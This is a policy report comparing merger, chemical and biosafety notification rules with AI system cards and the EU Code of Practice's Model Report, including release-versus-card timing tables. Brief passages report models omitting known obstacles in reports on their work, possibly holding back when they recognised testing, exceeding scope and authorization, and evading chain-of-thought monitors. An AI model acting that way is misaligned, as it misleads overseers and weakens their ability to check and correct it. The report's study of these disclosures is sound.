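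According to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026), the FTC objected that the judge had demanded evidence of an actual anticompetitive merger that the extra information would have prevented. This is a hard test for any new disclosure rule, since an agency can't easily show what it would have learned from documents that nobody had to give it. The business groups also had a serious argument, because the extra hours fell on every filer and most deals raise no competition problem. Under a milder test, the agency might have to try the longer form on a sample of filings and count how often it changed the decision whether to investigate.

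A federal AI office that wrote its own list of required test results could face the same kind of lawsuit. Congress could reduce the risk by putting the most important items in the statute and letting the office update the details.

### When the agency doesn't answer

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, an international treaty, provides a third arrangement. It covers trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. The exporting side must notify the importing country before the first shipment of an organism intended for release into the environment. Two deadlines run from the day the country receives the notification.

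*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, from the Convention on Biological Diversity, requires the importing country to acknowledge a notification in writing within 90 days and state whether it appears to contain the required information. The country must communicate a decision by day 270, which can be to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the period by a defined time. Days spent waiting for information from the exporter don't count. Missing either deadline doesn't imply consent. The country can let a shipment go ahead without further written consent after at least 90 days, but it must tell the exporter so.

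| | Mergers | New chemicals | Living modified organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic period | 30 days | 90 days | 270 days |
| Main way to get more time | Second request | Extension of up to 90 days, or agreed suspension | Defined extension, or request for information |
| If the deadline passes in silence | Companies may close | Company must await a finding | Exporter has no consent |
| Who bears the cost of delay | Customers and competitors | Manufacturer and its customers | Exporter and would-be growers |

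An understaffed merger agency has to choose which deals to examine and let the rest through. This is tolerable if most deals are harmless and the agency can spot the harmful ones within 30 days. If it can't, the public pays higher prices and may never learn which merger caused them. The agency is also under less pressure to hire, because there is no backlog of companies waiting for approval.

Under the chemical rule, the same shortage of staff creates a visible backlog. Manufacturers know exactly how long they have waited, and they complain to EPA and to Congress. Their complaints may lead to more reviewers, but also to a weaker law. Refunding the fee when a review is late gives the agency little reason to hurry and does little to compensate a manufacturer for a year without sales.

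The Cartagena default protects countries with few biosafety specialists. If silence counted as consent, a seed company could most easily enter countries whose governments were least able to check its product. But a government that doesn't want to decide can leave the notification unanswered, and the exporter gets no refund.

For a frontier model, the better default when a review deadline passes depends on whether the developer can reverse the release. Allowing release may be reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's own servers, but the chemical rule is safer for published weights. Executive Order 14409 does not specify what happens when its review period expires. If Congress sets a deadline for AI evaluators, their ability to meet it will depend on how many there are, as it does at EPA.

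### What the filer can keep secret

The HSR Act bars the agencies from publishing a filing or releasing it under a freedom-of-information request, though the government can use it in court. The agencies normally keep even the existence of a filing secret, unless they end the waiting period early and publish a notice. Companies can therefore hand over candid documents without showing them to rivals, but outsiders can't tell whether the agency missed something in them.

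Interested people can read a chemical notice, except for the parts that the company may keep confidential. Within five working days of receiving the notice, EPA must publish an announcement that lists the chemical's intended uses but normally identifies it only by generic class, so competitors don't learn the exact formula. Companies must justify their confidentiality claims. One manufacturer estimated that answering EPA's six questions about each claim took three times as long as using the agency's earlier template. Many claims made since the 2016 amendment last only ten years unless EPA approves an extension, and the first began to expire in June 2026, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *Recent Federal Developments For March 2026* (2026).

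The Cartagena Protocol also lets the notifier keep business secrets confidential, but it does not allow this for some information, including a general description of the organism, a summary of the risk assessment and any emergency plans. An AI law could likewise bar developers from claiming confidentiality for the summary of a model's hacking ability that the software maintainer needs.

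## Voluntary system cards and when they appeared

AI developers began describing their models to the public voluntarily, so they could decide what to write and when to publish it. Chemical makers and merging companies, by contrast, file because a statute requires it.

### From model cards to system cards

The practice began as a research proposal. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers publish a short document with each trained model, so that people could compare models on fairness as well as on the usual scores. They thought policymakers might use the cards to decide what to ask about a model. According to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), the proposed card had nine sections, including the training data, the test data, how the developer calculated performance, and ethical considerations. The 2018 paper's two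 sample cards described a smile detector and a toxic-language detector.

A smile detector does one job, so a table of its error rates for different groups of people gives buyers much of the information they need. Developers' cards for general-purpose models grew to cover more, because these models can do thousands of jobs, some of them dangerous, and their safety also depends on the filters and monitoring around them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hallucinations, mental health, unintended messages between AI agents and many other topics before it turns to the company's thresholds for dangerous capabilities on page 71.

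### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised "transparency reports" on what each system can do, where it falls short and what people should and shouldn't use it for, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). SSTI, a US non-profit that follows innovation policy, reported that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". They also promised to have models tested for their usefulness in hacking and in making biological weapons, according to the text in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*.

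The reporting promise contains no date. It also leaves each company to decide which releases are "significant", and it doesn't cover a release to selected partners. GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the announcement doesn't give principles for release decisions. A company could therefore report an alarming test result and still release the model without breaking the promise.

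The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit in Seoul and are dated May 21, 2024 (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Sixteen companies signed at first, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In the seventh commitment, they promised to "provide public transparency" on how they carried out the first six (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). They excepted information that would increase risk, or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" (quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute), a materiality test that each company applies to itself. The signatories also promised to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing (Fortune, 2025).

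The Seoul commitments set a deadline only for safety frameworks, which are general policies on how a developer will measure and manage severe risks. According to the UK government, developers that had not yet published one were to do so before the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. Neither set of commitments gave a deadline for reports on individual models, so a card published a year after release would have satisfied the letter of both.

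### Release days and card days

A simple subtraction shows how late a card was:

publication gap = day of the card − day of release

A positive gap means people could use the model before they could read about it. A gap of zero means the disclosure and the model came out at the same time, and a negative gap means the disclosure came first.

| Model | Release | Card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
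| Deep Research (OpenAI) | February 2, 2025, to top-tier subscribers | February 25, 2025 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025, to the public as "experimental" | April 16, 2025 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | No card |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | June 30, 2026 | June 30, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 3, 2026, to selected customers | September 3, 2026 | 0 |
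| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | September 22, 2026 | September 22, 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Week of October 28, 2026, to selected experts; November 10 to the public | Date unconfirmed | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9, 2026 | Date unconfirmed | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | November 17, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | November 18, 2026 | Date unconfirmed | Unknown |

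The dates for most of the 2026 releases come from the developers' own pages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) links to the model's card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has the same date that Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) gives for the model's release. Anthropic's *Announcements* gives the release date for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The date for Neon, Google's newest model, comes from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

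The size of a gap can depend on which release one counts from. OpenAI first released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, to subscribers to its most expensive personal plan. It published the card on the day it opened the tool to cheaper plans, so counting from the wider release would reduce the gap to zero. The same problem applies to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) announced the model on October 28, and Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reported that a select group of cybersecurity experts would get it that week. The public got it on November 10, according to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026). A card published that day would have been on time for the public but up to 13 days late for the first outside users.

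Staged release can also benefit readers. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It published a system card at the start of that preview, so everyone else could read about the model before they could use it.

The four confirmed cases from 2026 had no gap between the model's release and its system card, a clear improvement on the 2025 cases. However, those 2025 cases are well known because people complained about them, and other cards that year were on time. OpenAI published one for o3 on release day, two days after it released GPT-4.1 without one. Coverage was also incomplete in 2026, when OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. The improvement is also not entirely due to voluntary practice, since California's SB 53 required a transparency report by the time of release from January 2026.

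### "Experimental" and "not frontier"

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and anyone could use it for free. On April 3, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that Google had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. On April 9, Fortune reported that the missing card appeared to violate promises Google had made at the White House and in Seoul.

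One reasonable argument for waiting to publish a system card is that a developer may change an experimental model after hearing from its first users, so a card for the early version could mislead people about the later one. But calling a model experimental doesn't limit how many people use it or what they use it for. A free public trial exposes anyone who signs up to undiscovered faults, rather than only, say, 500 invited testers. If a disclosure rule exempts experiments, it should cap the number of users or the length of the trial.

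OpenAI gave a different reason for not publishing a separate system card for GPT-4.1, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. This reason has some merit too, because a model weaker than one already on the market probably adds little new danger. But readers can't confirm that the model is weaker without seeing test results, and a less capable model can still be easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. OpenAI later found a better solution for minor releases. The *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, with its own sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), hallucinations and deception. An addendum takes less work than a new card and still gives readers evidence about the smaller model's safety.

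In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, about Gemini 2.5 Pro. They called the delay in publishing the model's card "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Fortune. They also complained that the card was "minimal" and had no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether government testers had taken part. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, warned of a dangerous race if leading companies treated the commitments as optional.

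Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It said that its models underwent rigorous checks by outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". But TIME reported that Google had not given AISI access before deployment. The reply could still be accurate, since AISI can test a model after release, but that would be too late for people who started using Gemini 2.5 in March.

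Based on the wording of the Seoul commitments, the parliamentarians had a stronger case about content than about timing, because Google had promised to disclose who took part in testing but had never promised to publish by a particular date. The letter asked Google to set a specific timetable for future safety reports, which would have supplied the missing deadlines.

### Two cards from late 2026

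Cards published on time can still differ considerably in content. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared eight weeks apart. Zvi Mowshowitz's long critical review, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes and summarises much of the OpenAI card. The table draws on that review and on Anthropic's executive summary.

| | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
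|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Biology, hacking, AI self-improvement, alignment | Biology and chemistry, hacking, AI research, misuse, alignment |
| Methods | Tasks such as finding the bug in a failed OpenAI experiment, or training a small language model faster | Comparison with earlier Claude models; tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards |
| Outside testers | AISI and Irregular on hacking; SecureBio and Sequitur Research on biology | Outside tests of AI research ability, consistent with Anthropic's conclusion |
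| Known failures | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work; resistance to jailbreaks fell | Refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the agent test; got worse at handling conversations about tracking and surveillance |
| Safeguards | Changed limits on high-risk requests; looser hacking limits only for a small approved group; more monitoring for misaligned behaviour | Same biological safeguards as Claude Fable 5.1; a temporarily wider margin against jailbreaks |
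| Reason for release | Dangerous thresholds crossed, but the strongest safeguards yet | Most dangerous biological and chemical threshold not crossed; risk of catastrophe from misalignment low |

The last row matters most to a regulator. OpenAI concluded that both models had reached its "Critical" level for hacking, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement. Its case for release therefore depends on the safeguards. Anthropic's case on weapons depends more on the model's limits, because it treats Opus 5.5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones. A regulator should try to break the filters in both cases, and for Anthropic's model should also check whether the tests were hard enough to reveal what it can do.

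OpenAI's card also shows why outside testers are useful. In the company's own biology tests, GPT-6.2 Astra barely improved on its predecessor. Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions. Mowshowitz suspects the model recognised that it was being tested and held back. This is possible, since OpenAI reported more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra, but the testers may instead have set different tasks. Readers can see the disagreement only because OpenAI published outside results that differed from its own.

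Readers learn little from a tester's name unless they also know how many days the tester had and which version of the model it tested. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, said that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had lengthier testing periods than earlier models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. Without the number of days, an outsider can't judge whether a tester had enough time to test the models properly. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that early version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. A low score on an early version is reassuring if that version was stronger than the released model, but not if it was weaker.

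Mowshowitz's objections to the Mythos card concern the thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz quotes the card's results from an exercise in which teams used the model on difficult biological problems. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model stayed below the higher threshold, but asks what number would have crossed it. If the developer doesn't say in advance, it can change the threshold after seeing the results.

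He disputes outright Anthropic's conclusion that the model does not speed up its AI research enough to cross another threshold. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI. METR had just estimated that AI was accelerating work inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. This leaves little room for confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, but it doesn't prove Anthropic wrong, because the estimate concerned a newer internal model and 1.9 is still less than 2.

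Readers cannot tell from voluntary system cards which company's model is more dangerous. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) observe in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that laboratories often test different things, and even when they report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Each card is better suited to comparing a model with the same company's previous model.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

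*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025), the third edition of the index, scores companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose. The items cover how a company built its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored highest of the 13 companies, with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The fall probably overstates how much more secretive the companies became, because the researchers changed some questions and added new companies, including xAI, which pulled the average down.

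The pattern of missing information is more useful than the average. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations of capabilities and risks, but are weaker on explaining their methods, involving third parties and letting others reproduce the results. They also seldom report train-test overlap, the extent to which a model's training data contained the test questions. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, including all 50 that were in its training data. It scored only 80 per cent on the other 50, but a reader who sees just the overall score can't work that out.

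Companies that prepare their own transparency reports scored above average, as did signatories to the European Union's code of practice. The signatories' scores are only weak evidence that signing makes a company more open, since companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

### What voluntary practice does well, and what it can't enforce

In a voluntary system card, a developer can report a new danger without waiting for a regulator to revise a form, a process that took the FTC decades with its merger form. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra devotes 12 pages to the model's ability to evade monitoring, a subject few lawmakers would have listed in 2023. Developers can also correct cards quickly. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

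Voluntary cards can also be surprisingly frank. OpenAI disclosed that, in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But as with the disclosure of mortgage brokers' pay, a frank company can lose customers when its rivals don't have to disclose the same things.

The freedom to revise a card also has a drawback. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI changed the GPT-6.2 card's wording on AI self-improvement on launch day, from a claim that something was coming to a claim that it might happen some day. The change may have been a fair correction, but anyone who had read the card that morning would have had to reread it to find out. A dated log of the old and new wording would solve this with almost no effort.

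The White House promise is also weak because it covers only public releases. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI gave this explanation voluntarily. It could have shelved the model silently, or continued using it internally, without breaking the promise.

The most serious weakness of voluntary system cards is that they have no deadline, so a delay has no automatic consequence. The parliamentarians' letter came five months after the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, long after Google had published the card, and it could not compel Google to do anything. Bad publicity may slowly influence a company that cares about its reputation for safety.

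On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules, including mandatory risk assessments before developers train new frontier models or use them internally, and testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Regulators could block a release if they found the risk unacceptable. Anthropic has an interest in such rules, since they would burden it less than a rival that does little testing. The proposal would still address the problem that Google and xAI exposed in 2025, and system cards needn't become less detailed, because developers could publish more than the law required.

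## The European Union's report due by the day of release

Unlike the White House and Seoul promises, European rules set a deadline for a report on a new model. A developer that signs the EU's Code of Practice agrees to give the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose AI models, an unredacted Model Report on the risks of each of its most advanced models. The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the EU market. The AI Office may therefore see test results that would be too dangerous to publish in a system card, but it has no guaranteed time to read them before release.

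### Three duties in the AI Act

The Code is one way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 52 of the Act requires notice, Article 53 requires documentation, and Article 55 requires a risk assessment.

The duty of notice covers models with "systemic risk", which match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU. According to a question-and-answer page from the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs well ahead, so the Commission may be notified while the model is still in training, before it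 knows what the model will be able to do.

Article 53 covers general-purpose models more widely, though it exempts many open-source models from the documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk. The developer must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. Annex XI of the Act lists what it must contain, including the model's architecture, its training data, and the computing power and energy used to build it. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must add the model's evaluation results. Annex XII lists a shorter set of facts for companies that build their own products on the model.

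Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These are the most important duties for safety. The Code sets the form of the assessment and the date for sending it, neither of which the article prescribes.

Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with more than 1,400 participants and over 1,600 written submissions. The Commission published it on July 10, 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risk, and it contains the Model Report requirement. The Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign it must still obey the Act but can show compliance in another way.

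### What goes into the Model Report

The safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, sets out the Model Report in seven measures:

| Measure | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| 7.1 Description | Describe the model, its training, its versions and its uses; provide the principles it should follow, the topics it should refuse and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) |
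| 7.2 Reasons for proceeding | Justify in detail why the risks are acceptable; state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail; explain how the company made the decision |
| 7.3 Evidence | Provide risk estimates, all relevant evaluation results, samples from the tests, and details of safeguards and security; outline plans for the next six months |
| 7.4 Outside reports | Attach available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, or justify having used no outside evaluator |
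| 7.5 Risk landscape | Report discoveries that change the risks more widely, such as a much more efficient way of training models |
| 7.6 Updates | Revise the report when the justification weakens, and at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| 7.7 Delivery | Give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market |

The description required by Measure 7.1 must cover the model's use in developing, overseeing and evaluating other models. This provides some of the disclosure about internal deployment that Charnock and colleagues want, but the AI Office may not receive it until the model goes on sale, after months of internal use.

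Measure 7.2 is the most useful part for a regulator with little time. It requires the developer to write down in advance what would invalidate its justification for considering the model safe, and to update the report if any of those conditions occurs. For example, a developer might consider its model safe because filters block nearly all requests for help with hacking. That justification would fail if somebody found a reliable jailbreak, or if thieves copied the weights and ran the model without the filters. The AI Office can then watch for a few specific events instead of rereading the whole report every month.

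A related part of the Code partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic hadn't said what result would cross its threshold. Each signatory must have a Safety and Security Framework, a general policy for managing risk. For the main systemic risks, the Framework must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin, for instance because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do. But the developer chooses where the tiers lie, so it could still set them conveniently high.

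Measure 7.3 requires the developer to explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, how it got the best performance out of the model, and how the results compare with those of humans, where a comparison makes sense. The developer must also compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers push the model to its full ability. Finally, it must describe the access and resources it gave to its own testers and to outsiders, which would make it easier to interpret a tester's name in a system card.

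The developer must provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Samples let the AI Office see whether a score means what the developer thinks it means. Suppose a broken tool made the model fail in one out of ten runs of a hacking test, so the score understates its ability. The chance that five random samples include at least one of these runs is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

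Five samples will therefore miss the fault more often than not. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. The Office can ask for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples, but it needs the report first to know which evaluations to ask about.

Under Measure 7.4, outside evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, and the developer can attach a report without endorsing it. A developer may go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. Otherwise, the developer must explain its choice of evaluators.

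Measure 7.5 is unusual because it covers knowledge that matters beyond the model itself. One example is a technique that makes it easier to train a model across many separate data centres. This could help others train powerful models without one large, conspicuous site, so a regulator would want to know about it even if the accompanying model were harmless. Another example is a change that makes a model's written reasoning, which developers use to monitor the model, harder for humans to follow.

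A developer must also update the report if the model's abilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or more computing power for each answer. Serious incidents can also require an update. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish a full new risk assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. Unlike the restart rule for mortgages, this requirement adds no waiting period. The developer must give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it. If it approves an update on a Friday and releases the changed model on Monday, the AI Office may not see the update until the following Friday.

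### The fifteen business days

Under the Code, a developer must write the Model Report before placing the model on the market, but need only give it to the AI Office by that time. The developer can therefore send it on release day, which makes the disclosure concurrent with release. Summaries of the Code can make the deadline sound stricter. For example, the *Overview of the Code of Practice* by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, states that the report "must be submitted prior to release".

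The developer may send the report even later, by up to 15 business days, if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith and the developer provides an interim report without delay. The interim report contains the reasons for proceeding (Measure 7.2) and the changes to the risk landscape (Measure 7.5).

Suppose a developer learns on October 1, 2026, that a model now in training will pass the compute threshold, and it places the model on the EU market on Monday, March 1, 2027. If it uses all the time available at each step, the dates are:

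| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 15, 2026 | The developer notifies the Commission under Article 52 |
| November 12, 2026 | It approves its Framework, four weeks after the notice |
| November 19, 2026 | The AI Office has the Framework, five business days later |
| Before March 1, 2027 | The developer completes the full risk assessment and writes the Model Report |
| March 1, 2027 | The AI Office has the Model Report, or the interim report |
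| March 22, 2027 | The AI Office has the full Model Report, if it accepted the delay |

The developer must also approve the Framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, so by February 15 in this case. This deadline matters only if the developer gives notice less than six weeks before release.

By release day in this example, the AI Office has known about the model for four and a half months and has had the developer's general policy for more than three, but it may still have none of the test results. With the delay, people in the EU could use the model for three weeks before the AI Office saw the evidence. The interim report would contain the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable, but it need not include the evaluation results, samples or outside reports that an official would use to check that conclusion.

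Incident reports are due sooner. If the developer learned on March 3 that its model had contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach, it would have to send the AI Office a first report by March 8. The AI Office could learn of the breach two weeks before it received the full results of the hacking tests.

The delay may make reports more accurate, because a model can change in its last days before release, and a developer that had to deliver a polished document by then might freeze the text early. Developers also can't use the delay to finish testing, because they must complete the full assessment before release. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the AI Office can still ask for stronger filters or a withdrawal in the fourth week. But Measure 7.7 also allows the delay for models with published weights, which people could have downloaded thousands of times by March 22. A better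 rule would refuse the delay for any model whose weights the developer plans to publish.

Under the Code's first draft, from November 2024, developers would have notified the AI Office two weeks before training began. The AI Office could then have asked how the developer would protect the weights and when it would pause training to test the model. But it would have learned nothing about the finished model's abilities, so the early notice could not have replaced a report before release. Under Article 52, the AI Office may still receive notice close to the start of training if the developer knows from its plans that the run will pass the threshold. Neither arrangement gives the AI Office evidence of the finished model's abilities before release, when it would be most useful.

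The report is due by the day the developer first supplies the model in the EU as part of its business, whether for payment or free. A developer that releases a model in the United States in January and in Europe in March can deliver its report in March. A developer that first releases the model to a few trusted partners in Europe has probably already placed it on the market, since the Act sets no minimum number of customers.

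### What other readers receive

Downstream companies get their information under the transparency chapter, which the European Commission (2025) published with a Model Documentation Form. The form marks some facts for authorities and others for companies building on the model. A signatory must complete the form by the time it places the model on the market. It must also publish contact details that downstream companies can use to request the facts marked for them. If those companies need more information to understand the model's abilities and limits, the signatory normally has 14 days to provide it.

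When an insurer buys a claims-handling tool, this information would usually go not to the insurer but to the company that sells the tool, which could pass on what the insurer needs to know. Much of the information is technical, such as the kinds of input the model accepts and how to connect it to other software. It helps the seller build a working product, but the seller may not learn how often the model misreads a medical bill unless it asks or runs its own tests.

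The public gets less information than the AI Office, and the Code sets no date for publishing it. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but the developer may remove commercial secrets and anything that would help people get around its safeguards. A developer could give the AI Office its report on March 1 and publish the summary in May. The American state laws set a date for the public document but require less detail.

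The Code doesn't require a public summary for a "similarly safe or safer" model. To qualify, the model must score no higher than an assessed reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different danger. OpenAI gave a similar reason for publishing no card for GPT-4.1. Under the Code, the developer has to run the benchmarks and justify the exemption to the AI Office, so the Office can check the claim, but customers can't.

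Article 53 also requires a public summary of the content used to train the model, mainly for copyright holders. The summary wouldn't help the software maintainer in the earlier example. She has no right to the Model Report, and she isn't a downstream company unless she builds the model into her own program.

After release, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including the one with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The signatory normally can't hold back their findings for more than 30 business days. These evaluations are a valuable check on the developer's own results, but they begin when attackers may already have the model.

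### Signatures and the argument over burden

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Many signatories are smaller companies that the systemic-risk rules may never apply to, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much of the frontier the Model Report covers.

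Meta announced on July 18, 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to Khayat, a lawyer at the French firm UGGC Avocats. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. That month the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI-governance professionals, reported that other companies had attacked the EU's digital rules in general as too burdensome and that some wanted the Commission to postpone the AI rules, but the Commission refused.

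In response to Kaplan's point, the Commission says that the Code creates no new obligations because it only describes one way to meet those in the Act. This is legally correct, but Article 55 does not mention five random samples or reports every six months, and a company could reasonably worry that officials will come to treat the Code's details as the Act's minimum requirements. But developers that do not sign must report their measures to the AI Office, preferably with an analysis of how these differ from the Code, as the Commission explains in a separate set of answers. They may also face more requests for information and for access to their models.

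The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting stressed, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, that the Code is voluntary and that the safety chapter concerns only one subset of the Act's obligations. They also wrote several concessions into the text. Developers can cover related models in one report and refer to documents the AI Office already has. Small companies can give less detail. Developers can skip the six-monthly update if a more capable model will replace the current one on the market in less than a month. They can replace many of the listed security measures with others that achieve the same aim.

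The burden seems tolerable for the few developers that owe the report. They already run most of these evaluations for their system cards, and writing up the rest costs little compared with training a frontier model. They are also a much smaller group than the companies that had to fill in the longer American merger form.

Keeping the reports secret is a more serious concern than the paperwork. A Model Report can include a company's plans for the next six months and its most valuable discoveries about training, and a thief would learn a great deal from an office that held the reports of five rival developers. The Act requires officials to keep the information confidential and protect it against hackers, but a developer has to trust them to succeed. The Code allows only the redactions that national security law requires. But if a developer could redact whatever it considered sensitive, the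 AI Office would again have to rely on the developer's judgement of what the Office needs to see.

The reports also burden the AI Office. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new models on four days between November 9 and 18, 2026. If all four releases had reached Europe on those days and each developer had used the full delay, the reports would have arrived between November 30 and December 9. Unlike EPA's chemical reviewers, the AI Office would not have a visible queue, because an unread report doesn't hold up a release.

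### Enforcement since August 2026

For the Code's first year, the Commission promised not to fault signatories that were still implementing their commitments. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request corrective measures. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million, far more than California's maximum.

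These penalties are for breaking the Act. A signatory that sends its Model Report a week late has broken a voluntary commitment, and the Commission would probably still have to prove a breach of the Act before fining it. Following the Code is also not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, as the Code itself states. A signatory can withdraw from the Code at any time, but it would then have to prove compliance another way.

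The AI Office used its powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, gives the date as August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other covered copyright and went to companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

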